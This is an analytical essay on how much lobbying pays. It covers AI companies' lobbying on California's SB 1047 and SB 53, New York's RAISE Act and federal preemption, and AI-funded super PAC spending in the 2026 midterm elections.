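The best-known estimate of the return to lobbying comes from a tax break. In 2004, Congress let multinational companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of no more than 5.25%, instead of the normal 35%. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) used audited tax disclosures to compare what companies gained with what they had spent on lobbying for the provision. They gained more than $220 for every dollar spent. The drugmaker Eli Lilly reported lobbying costs of $8.52 million and gained more than $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009).

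That figure includes the entire tax saving, which is right only if Congress would not have passed the measure without lobbying. It also comes from a campaign that succeeded. Mazza told The Christian Science Monitor that nobody knows whether such returns are normal, because the benefit of lobbying is usually impossible to measure. A report carried by the Florida radio station WFIT (2012) points out that some companies probably lose money on lobbying.

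*Lobbying and Taxes* (Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons, 2009) covers all American companies with public accounts, which avoids the problem of studying a single success. Companies that lobbied more in one year paid lower tax rates the next. For the average company that lobbied, spending 1% more was associated with a tax rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower. This relationship cannot hold for large increases, because even at the lower figure, a 70% increase in lobbying spending would eliminate a 35% tax rate. Companies that plan to claim more tax breaks may also hire more lobbyists, in which case lobbying would not be the only cause of their lower rates.

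Investors seem to think lobbying makes companies more valuable. In January 2006 the lobbyist Jack Abramoff pleaded guilty to bribing politicians, and the scandal made lobbying harder for everyone. Borisov, Goldman and Gupta (2014), in *The corporate value of (corrupt) lobbying*, found that for every extra $100,000 a company had spent on lobbying over the previous three years, it lost about $1.2 million in market value around the time of the plea. Because the timing of the plea had nothing to do with any one company's plans, this is a cleaner test than most. But it measures only what investors believed, and part of the loss may reflect fear of further prosecutions.

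Kang provides the most careful estimate for ordinary legislation. Kang tracked 538 individual energy policies through 445 bills in the Congress of 2007–08, because Congress often drops a provision from one bill and passes it in another. On average, lobbying changed the chance that a policy became law by only 0.05 percentage points. A group would have had to spend at least $3 million, with nobody else lobbying, to change the chance by 1.2 points. Opposing groups cancelled about a fifth of the direct effect of one another's spending.

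Lobbying can earn companies high returns even when it has very small effects on the law. The average return was 137% to 152% because the average policy was worth more than $500 million to a group, and raising the chance of winning $500 million by 0.1 percentage points is worth $500,000. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Kang (2015) adds that the policies were worth over $400 billion to the major oil companies, which spent $160 million on lobbying.

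Kang's figure of 0.05 points is probably so much smaller than Meng and Rode's 13 because most of the 538 policies Kang studied were obscure and had little chance of passing, while Waxman–Markey was a major bill that many companies fought over at once. A serious attempt to regulate frontier developers would be more like Waxman–Markey.

### Why there is so little money in politics

If lobbying paid as well as the tax study suggests, companies should do much more of it. Zingales notes that Google spent $16 million on lobbying in 2014, or 0.02% of its $80 billion revenue. In the sample that Cowgill and colleagues used, 84% of companies never lobbied at all. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed studies of votes in Congress and found that campaign contributions usually had little detectable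 effect. They concluded that most donors give because they enjoy taking part in politics, not because they expect a financial return. Their argument is about contributions, however, and most companies that both donate and lobby spend more on lobbying.

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues interviewed lobbyists to identify 98 policy issues, chosen at random, and followed each for four years. The side with more money and staff was only slightly more likely to win. This is strong evidence against a simple version of the resistance prediction because the researchers did not pick famous victories.

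The status quo can explain part of the result, because inertia already favors a company that wants to stop a law. Suppose that, in the worked example with five firms, inertia is worth as much to the industry as $300 million of spending. The industry then needs to spend only $20 million to keep its 80% chance of winning, while the supporter still spends $80 million. An observer who saw the industry win four times out of five while spending a quarter as much might conclude that money is useless. If inertia were worth $500 million, the supporter would give up and neither side would spend anything.

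Inertia is strong in Congress. Of the 538 energy policies, 92% failed and most never reached the floor of either chamber. Baumgartner and colleagues add that existing policy reflects the past victories of wealthy groups, so those groups now only need to defend it. That helps AI companies as long as few safety rules exist.

Companies also choose which policies to lobby on. In Kang's data, Congress passed none of the 78 policies on which no energy group lobbied, 4.4% of those that drew only opposition, and 13.8% of those on which both sides lobbied. Companies probably ignore proposals that have no chance of passing and spend their money opposing those that could pass and hurt them. If so, a simple comparison of spending and results understates what lobbying achieves, and in this data it would even suggest that opposing a policy helps it pass.

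Some influence occurs before a policy is proposed, and Kang warns that the study cannot detect proposals that legislators never made because they expected a fight. Research on earlier stages of policymaking supports this concern. *IG Influence on Policy Proposals and Passage* cites a study of California by Kroeger, which found that bills sponsored by interest groups were more likely to become law. However, groups may sponsor bills that would have passed anyway.

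Zingales compares large companies to a Mafia boss whose threats are so credible that he rarely has to carry them out. Hidden influence of this kind is a risky explanation because it fits any level of spending, with high spending taken as evidence of power and low spending as evidence of even greater power. Researchers can test it only by looking at what happens to the laws themselves.

### Voters and other omissions

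In the contest model, a law is a prize that goes to whoever spends more effectively. In practice, legislators also have their own opinions, and campaigners give money to causes from which they expect no personal gain. Companies often try to weaken a bill instead of blocking it, and some may support it. Lobbyists also provide information that can improve a law. The OECD's *Corporate influence in competition policymaking* (2025) accepts that companies have a legitimate role in policymaking, but notes that it is hard to distinguish from undue influence.

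The model's most serious omission is voters who punish politicians over an issue they care about. Voting takes almost no money or effort, so 100 million households can threaten a legislator without solving the problem of who pays for a campaign. Suppose public attention is worth $500 million of spending to the supporters of the law in the worked example. The five firms' chance of blocking the law falls from 80% to 50%, even though they raise their spending from $320 million to $500 million. If public attention is worth $2 billion, as much as the largest stake in the industry, the firms give up and the law passes. A surge in industry spending can therefore mean that companies are losing influence over an issue. The spending may even hurt them if it attracts more attention, an effect the model also ignores.

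Nobody has measured what public attention is worth in dollars, but an example in Kang's data suggests that it matters. Of the 493 energy policies that failed in 2007–08, Congress passed only two in the following four years. Both were measures to prevent oil spills, and the only energy groups that lobbied on them in the earlier Congress had opposed them. Congress passed them in 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico.

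## What AI companies have gained from lobbying

In 2022 Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia had no federal lobbyists, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). By the second quarter of 2026, those three, together with Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, were paying 324. Between those dates, California, New York and Congress made the first big American decisions about frontier AI. They are an early test of whether the industry's money buys weaker rules.

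### What the disclosures record

American law requires companies that lobby the federal government to file quarterly reports. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June lists seven issue areas, more than a dozen bills, the parts of government it lobbied and its lobbyists' names. It does not state whether Anthropic supported or opposed any of the bills. Each company gives only one spending total, rounded to the nearest $10,000, so outsiders cannot tell how much it spent on lobbying about safety rules and how much on export controls or defence contracts.

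The reports do not cover lobbying of state governments, which have passed the main American laws on frontier AI. They also leave out much paid advice. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives the example of TurbineOne, a defence company that gets help with its AI messaging from a lobbying firm. The firm has not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so nobody has to disclose the fees.

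Published totals can also count the same money twice. A company's own figure should already include what it paid outside firms, but those firms also file separate reports. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, a database of the filings, therefore uses whichever figure is larger instead of adding them. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives $1.1 million for Anthropic in the last quarter of 2025, whereas Anthropic reported $840,000. The difference is probably outside firms' fees that the newspaper counted twice.

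### Spending since 2024

The table gives spending in millions of dollars. Anthropic's figures up to early 2026 come from the filings on LegiList. The 2025 totals for OpenAI and Meta come from Issue One's count, as reported in Particle's *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.72 | 3.13 | 1.56 | 1.97 |
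| OpenAI | about 1.8 | just under 3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Meta | 24.4 | 26.3 | about 7.0 | 5.99 |

Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than the newer AI companies, but their spending has grown little. Amazon spent $4.4 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), and almost the same in the second quarter of 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) reports that Google spent $3.57 million and Microsoft $2.69 million in that later quarter. By then, Anthropic's quarterly spending had risen nearly twentyfold since early 2024.

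Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, 23% more than in the second, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three companies' own filings for that quarter add up to $4.42 million. POGO probably also includes some outside firms' fees, so its growth rate is more trustworthy than its total.

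These sums are tiny relative to the companies' revenue. Anthropic spent $3.5 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, about 0.02% of its revenue. OpenAI's share for 2025 was also about 0.02%, based on the $13.07 billion in revenue reported in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026). Zingales calculated the same share for Google in 2014. Anthropic's share has fallen since the third quarter of 2025, when it spent $1 million on lobbying, or 0.07% of the $1.4 billion in revenue that Nolan reported. In the contest model, too, spending rises more slowly than the stakes when the other side is weak.

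Most of Meta's lobbying may have little to do with AI, since the company also lobbies on children's online safety, privacy and digital trade. Amazon has lobbied on telehealth and music licensing. Lobbying by Anthropic and OpenAI is easier to interpret because AI is their whole business, though most of what they lobby on is not safety regulation.

Researchers have tried to isolate AI lobbying by searching filings for keywords. Bloomberg Government found that outside firms earned almost $130 million in 2025 from clients whose filings mentioned AI or related terms. That total excludes in-house lobbyists and includes a client's whole fee even if AI was one of ten subjects. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* counted everyone who reported AI work at least once that year, which came to more than 3,500 people.

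Some of this lobbying money comes from the industry's opponents. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants AI companies to respect copyright, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers, a music-rights group, spent more on outside lobbyists than Anthropic did.

### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and, from 2026, yearly outside audits. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly grave harm. The state Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May.

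In July Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. Among other changes, it wanted him to drop a planned state agency and bar the attorney general from suing companies before any harm had occurred. In August Wiener removed the agency and limited early lawsuits mainly to imminent threats. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from Congress. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

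The amendments are better evidence of company influence than the veto, because they closely follow a written request. Newsom had other reasons to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress opposed it, as did well-known AI researchers who feared it would harm open-source models. He also vetoed roughly one in six of the bills that reached him that year.

Newsom said he objected to the bill because it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous. This is hard to accept as his real reason, because a year later he signed a law that also covers only the largest models but requires much less of their developers. In the month before the veto, he had signed 17 other bills on generative AI, most of which threatened frontier developers far less. The resistance prediction implies this pattern, though one governor's choices in one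 year cannot confirm it.

### California's SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. In June 2025 they recommended more transparency, reporting of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener based SB 53 on these recommendations. The bill requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

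OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law has only a narrow version of this, which lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reports. Several trade associations opposed the bill, while Anthropic endorsed it shortly before the final votes. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but Wiener dropped the requirement before the bill passed.

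Lobbying is only one possible reason why SB 53 is so much milder than SB 1047. The experts had stressed transparency, and Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign. But if Wiener asked for less because he expected another veto, the companies were still benefiting from their success in 2024, and that benefit would not appear in any record of what they spent in 2025.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act by large majorities in June 2025. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Trade groups and technology investors, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, campaigned against it. A new industry-funded super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections, also attacked the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress.

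According to press reports, Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed to replace almost all of the act's text with that of California's law. The sponsors got some of the original text restored. In December she signed the act on the condition that the legislature amend it, which it did in early 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans release of unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
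| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of training computation | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |

The amendments removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fine by 90%. But New York kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's, and the amended act creates an office to oversee developers, which California's law does not. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

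Much of the rewriting could have been meant to match California's law, since two similar laws are cheaper to follow than two different ones. New York governors also often demand amendments before they sign a bill. Neither explanation rules out industry pressure, because companies that had already accepted California's terms had good reason to ask for the same ones in New York.

### Federal preemption

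In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for *preemption*, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Tech Oversight (2026), a campaign group, also lists Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that want to block state AI laws. Preemption was a dominant subject of AI lobbying that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state rules.

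In May 2025 the House of Representatives included a ban on state AI regulation in its tax and spending bill. Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban to tie federal broadband money to states' compliance, partly because the Senate's budget procedure excludes most ordinary regulation. Negotiators then shortened it to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and artists' rights. The deal collapsed within days, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once the ban was clearly going to lose.

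The companies lost to organised opponents. Republican governors and attorneys general from both parties wanted to keep their states' powers, while child-safety groups and the music industry wanted to protect state laws. This was closer to Wilson's interest-group politics than to a contest between an industry and an unorganised public.

In September Cruz said the idea of preempting state AI laws was "not at all dead", in an interview cited in Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026). House leaders tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defence bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. Under the order, states with such laws could also lose some broadband money.

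An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so the companies got much less than they had sought from Congress. Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week after the order. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a preemption law, but none of the main federal AI bills of late 2026 would override stronger state laws.

It is hard to tell how much the companies contributed to the order, because Trump's advisers already wanted light regulation and faster competition with China. It is also unclear how much lobbying contributed to Nvidia's biggest success. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts*, Nvidia won permission to sell AI chips to China, and Congress dropped limits on such sales from its defence bill. Nvidia had increased its lobbying nearly eightfold in 2025, but Trump was also using chip exports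 in trade talks.

Lobbying did not give AI companies reliable control over the administration. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in June 2026 that took its models offline. The government also delayed OpenAI's latest model. Both companies reported record lobbying that quarter, which probably reflects their trouble with the government as much as their political strength.

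### Influence outside the lobbying reports

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), an early study of regulatory capture in AI, Kevin Wei and colleagues tried to map less visible kinds of influence. They interviewed 17 experts on AI policy and counted how many mentioned each channel. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in ten and control of information in nine. The media and the industry's status among officials each came up in seven. These counts reflect what the experts worried about in 2024 and don't measure how often a channel changed a rule.

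*Agenda-setting* means influencing which problems officials discuss and which solutions they consider. Issue One notes that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Oracle's Larry Ellison and the investor Marc Andreessen sit on a White House advisory council on AI. Lobbying reports don't assign a value to seats like these.

Staff moves are easier to trace. All eight Anthropic lobbyists on LegiList had previously worked in Congress, the White House or a federal department. One was the White House's liaison to the Senate until January 2025, and another was deputy chief of staff to a member of the House until January 2026. Such hiring is normal in Washington because former officials know how to draft a bill and whom to call, and it does not prove improper influence. The data do not cover moves from companies into government.

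Companies also fund research and supply the computing power that many academics need. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, 2021) compares the technology industry's funding of universities with the tobacco industry's earlier efforts to influence science. The comparison is a reason for suspicion, but a researcher who takes company money may still reach conclusions the company dislikes.

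Expertise may matter most, because officials often depend on the companies to explain the technology. If companies use this advantage to overwhelm regulators with technical evidence, the written comments that federal agencies invite before making a rule should show it. To test this, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, gathered 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten agencies. They removed very short comments and form letters, then used a language model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

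Businesses, the largest group, cited fewer sources than any other type of organisation. Comments from universities, government bodies, campaign groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so companies may leave some of the formal argument to them.

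Businesses were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work. Just 38 commenters made 55% of all self-citations, and only ten of those commenters were businesses. But when businesses did cite their own research, 64% of it had not passed peer review, compared with 38% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations.

These results count against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with evidence in public, but they do not show that companies lack influence. Tran and colleagues measured what commenters supplied, not what agencies did with it, and a company with good access can make its case in a private meeting. Tran and colleagues cite Susan Yackee and others, who found that well-funded commenters, especially businesses, had more effect on final rules. They also cite Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references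 to comments came with no change to the binding text.

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that safety work can itself become a means of influence. In their view, a company that tests its own models and publishes the results encourages regulators to rely on voluntary standards that the industry controls. OpenAI's request that voluntary agreements count as compliance with SB 53 fits this description.

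Yew and Judge's argument is harder to apply to SB 53. The law lets each developer set its own standard by writing its own safety framework, but a developer that breaks its published framework can now be fined, so a voluntary promise has become a legal duty. Yew and Judge rely on examples and legal analysis, and a determined critic could describe any safety research as a way to avoid regulation. A useful test is whether a company supports making its own practices binding. Anthropic did so with SB 53, although this was a small concession because it already published such a framework.

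### Resistance while few voters were watching

Public Citizen cites years of polls in which large majorities of Americans wanted AI regulation. But few voters in 2024 and 2025 chose candidates because of AI safety, so public opinion put little pressure on governors. In California and New York, strong bills passed easily through the legislature, and the governor was the main obstacle. Companies there had to persuade one person, who could weaken or veto a bill at little political risk.

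The companies' main success was keeping a ban on releasing dangerous models out of both state laws. This kind of rule threatened the industry's revenue most directly. Both laws still require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. This supports a moderate form of the resistance prediction, in which concentrated interests weaken safety laws more often than they prevent them.

The record does not fit the stronger claim that AI companies can block safety laws more easily as they grow richer. Anthropic's value and lobbying both grew enormously between 2024 and 2026, while the number of American states with a frontier safety law rose from zero to two. The richest companies also disagreed with one another, so larger stakes did not unite the industry. Four prominent decisions are too few to separate the effect of lobbying from the views of two governors and a president, and all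 four came before Anthropic's share sale made the gains so visible.

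## Election spending in 2026 and why AI money is on both sides

In 2024 and 2025, AI companies fought safety laws mainly by persuading officials already in office. In 2026, people who had grown rich from AI tried to influence who held office, and they spent many times what OpenAI and Anthropic spent on federal lobbying. Most of the money went through super PACs, which are legally barred from coordinating their spending with candidates. Some donors backed opponents of strict regulation, while others backed its supporters.

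### The two main networks

Leading the Future, initially the larger fund, launched in August 2025. It advocates light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. Its committees include American Mission, which supports Republicans, and Think Big, which supports Democrats.

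In April 2026, the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Two months later, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) put the amount at just over $75 million. The larger figure probably includes pledges and money held by affiliates that do not report to the Federal Election Commission. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the network had spent only $28.4 million by mid-October.

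Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, leads the network. It wants stronger safeguards and defends states' right to pass their own. Its parent, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) describes three linked committees, one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both.

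Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later gave $1 million of his own to the network's super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) points out that Anthropic barred the group from spending the company's money on elections. This restriction matters less than it seems to, because the group can use Anthropic's money for its other work and put more of its remaining donations into campaigns.

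The networks disagree less about policy than their rivalry suggests. Both accept some safety rules and want to protect children online. Their main dispute is over preemption, and Leading the Future says it too wants "strong and smart guardrails", provided they are national.

By late June, groups that favoured stronger AI rules had outspent groups that favoured lighter ones, by nearly $28 million to $22 million, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. More supporters of regulation joined in the autumn. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million of spending, and Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, spent $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported.

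### The method copied from crypto

Leading the Future took its method from Fairshake, a super PAC network that cryptocurrency companies built for the 2024 elections. Sledge describes the method as raising a huge fund and using it to punish candidates who favour regulation and reward allies in both parties. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) finds that the big AI donors have followed this method closely. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm also helped fund Fairshake.

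Fairshake's advertisements in the crucial races of 2024 avoided mentioning crypto, according to Fortune (2024). Leading the Future did much the same. In Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. This works even if voters don't care about the donor's cause, because they vote for Gober on other grounds and he still knows who paid for the advertisement.

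Fairshake's best-known target was Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto critic who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. It spent about $40 million to defeat him in 2024 and claimed credit when he lost. In July 2025 Congress passed a law the industry wanted, the GENIUS Act, which set federal rules for stablecoins (crypto tokens tied to the value of a currency). Eighteen Senate Democrats voted for it.

Many people in Washington concluded that Brown's defeat had frightened lawmakers. It may have, but President Trump had also promised to help crypto, and his party had just won both chambers of Congress. Any fear was also not enough to win the crypto industry Senate support for its biggest legislative priority in 2026, The American Prospect reported, although the industry was spending more on the midterms than ever.

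### What the published totals include

Published totals for 2026 range from $79 million to $250 million, mostly because they include different spending. The lowest comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives the highest, which adds about $170 million spent by crypto super PACs.

Two figures near $110 million are easy to confuse. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that AI committees had raised $107 million by August and had about half of it left to spend. *Election results* (White) reports $112 million in AI and crypto spending in the general election alone. Campaign Legal Center's total of more than $180 million counts gifts, including gifts to nonprofits that may never spend them on a federal race.

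| Amount | Whose money | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $79 million | AI super PACs | Spending in 68 House and Senate races, primaries included |
| $107 million | AI committees | Money raised by mid-August |
| $112 million | AI and crypto super PACs | Spending in the general election only |
| Over $180 million | AI companies, executives and investors | Gifts to super PACs and nonprofits by September |
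| $250 million | AI and crypto super PACs | Spending in primaries and the general election |

The $79 million is the best figure for direct AI spending on the congressional elections, but it leaves out races for state office. Leading the Future funded a committee that supported Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and Meta set up committees for state races. Some of the federal money is also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that Leading the Future's network passed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

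None of these sums is large for an American election. Outside groups spent a total of $3.69 billion on the House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed*, so AI super PACs accounted for about 2% of that spending. They were unusual in how few people funded them and how much they spent on a single primary.

### New York's 12th District

That primary took place in Manhattan on 23 June 2026. The 12th District is so Democratic that the party's nominee almost always wins the seat. The candidates included Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act; Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, who had supported the act; and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy.

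Leading the Future attacked Bores early. *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (Shaw, 2026) reported in April that the industry had already spent more than $2.4 million against him, and the network's total reached about $8 million. Groups that favoured regulation spent $19 million to support him, according to Rogelberg. Public First spent between $13 million and $15 million of that, depending on the count. The former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to support Lasher.

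Lasher won with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second. In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them. He then promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores, and by October he was calling for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

Leading the Future had therefore spent $8 million to replace one supporter of regulation with another. Public First's side had outspent it by more than two to one and still lost. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that a backlash against the attacks had lifted Bores to within a few thousand votes of victory (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). He may be right, but he wanted Bores to win, and observers had expected Lasher to win anyway. In a race that close, any one of the attacks, the $19 million or Bloomberg's money could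 have changed the result.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted to show that it would target anyone who led a push for regulation without the industry's input, while Public First, which spent more, wanted to show that such a person could count on help. Legislators considering sponsoring a safety bill have now seen both signals.

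### The South Carolina Senate race

Leading the Future spent more on the Senate race in South Carolina than on any other competitive general election. No Democrat had won a Senate race in the state since 1998. Two of its super PACs supported the Republican incumbent, Darline Graham. One of them, Building the Future, is a new committee that promotes data centres. Stan puts the pair's spending at $4.8 million, Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) at $4.5 million and White at nearly $4.1 million. The three probably used different cut-off dates or counted different committees.

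Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a doctor who called her "Data Center Darline". Andrews' advertisements portrayed Graham as the president's puppet and as caring more about promoting a data centre than about the cost of living.

The money may have hurt Graham more than it helped him, since it gave Andrews evidence for her attack. But the race is poor evidence about safety regulation. Andrews campaigned on data centres, prices and Trump's unpopularity together, so the result cannot show which of them moved voters, and none of them is a demand for testing AI models.

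### Why a high win rate proves little

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman said that the network had supported the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, split the races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

A donor who backed the favourite in the same 74 easy races and chose by coin toss in the other 18 would expect to win 83 of the 92, or 90%, without changing any result. Fairshake's claimed rate is barely higher. Its 10 wins in the other 18 races don't measure the effect of its money either, because nobody knows how many of those candidates would have won without it.

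The crypto industry's 2024 record has the same weakness. White found that 82% of the candidates endorsed that year by Stand With Crypto, a campaign group linked to the exchange Coinbase, already had at least a 75% chance of winning.

Leading the Future's first wins were mostly easy too. In early March, it supported two Republicans who won primaries for safe Republican seats in Texas, one of them with Trump's endorsement, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). It also supported Laurie Buckhout, who won a primary in North Carolina but lost to the Democratic incumbent in November. In mid-March, AI and crypto groups spent nearly $20 million on contested Democratic primaries in Illinois and mostly lost, according to Brown's *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (2026). Sledge calculated that only 5% of AI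 super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October.

White compared the AI and crypto groups' primary spending with the results in 88 seats. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91%, but only 72% of the money was spent on the winning side, because they lost some of the most expensive contests.

Spending on a safe seat can be worthwhile. The primary decides who goes to Congress, so a few hundred thousand dollars may help choose a member who will serve for decades. Even when the favourite needs no help, a donation may earn the donor gratitude and access. A win rate doesn't measure these benefits.

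Fairshake and its allies spent $64 million, more than the industry had ever spent on one race, to stop Brown from returning to the Senate in Ohio's special election, but he won. Fairshake spent about half of its $154.5 million supporting candidates who lost. Its one victory in a competitive general election was in Nebraska, where it spent almost $13.5 million against the independent Dan Osborn.

### Did the money fail?

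By the morning after the election, news organisations had called twelve competitive races in which AI or crypto super PACs had spent money. The side they backed lost nine, and White said "they got clobbered". But crypto accounts for most of the losses, and Ohio alone accounts for most of the money. AI groups spent money in nine of the twelve races, and the table lists what they did in those nine, including in the primaries.

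| Race | AI group | Aim | Spending | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | Elect Graham (R) | $4.1–4.8 million | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Elect Rogers (R) | Just over $1 million | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First | Elect Marques (R) | $960,000 | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Re-elect Collins (R) | $810,000 | Lost |
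| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future | Elect Buckhout (R) | $509,000 | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Elect Hinson (R) | $171,000 | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Re-elect Marshall (R) | $81,000 | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First | Re-elect Ricketts (R) | $263,000 | Won |
| North Carolina 1st | Guardrails Alliance | Defeat Buckhout (R) | $612,000 | Won |
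| Colorado 8th | Public First | Defeat Evans (R) | $600,000 | Won |

The results in this table follow party much more closely than AI policy. Seven of the eight attempts to elect a Republican failed, including one by Public First, and both attempts to defeat a Republican succeeded. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers and took at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts. *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* (Yglesias, 2026) notes that the result was a little over four points more Democratic than public polling had suggested. The donors therefore could not have fully allowed for it. Most of the Republicans Public First had supported in close races also lost, although it called the night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

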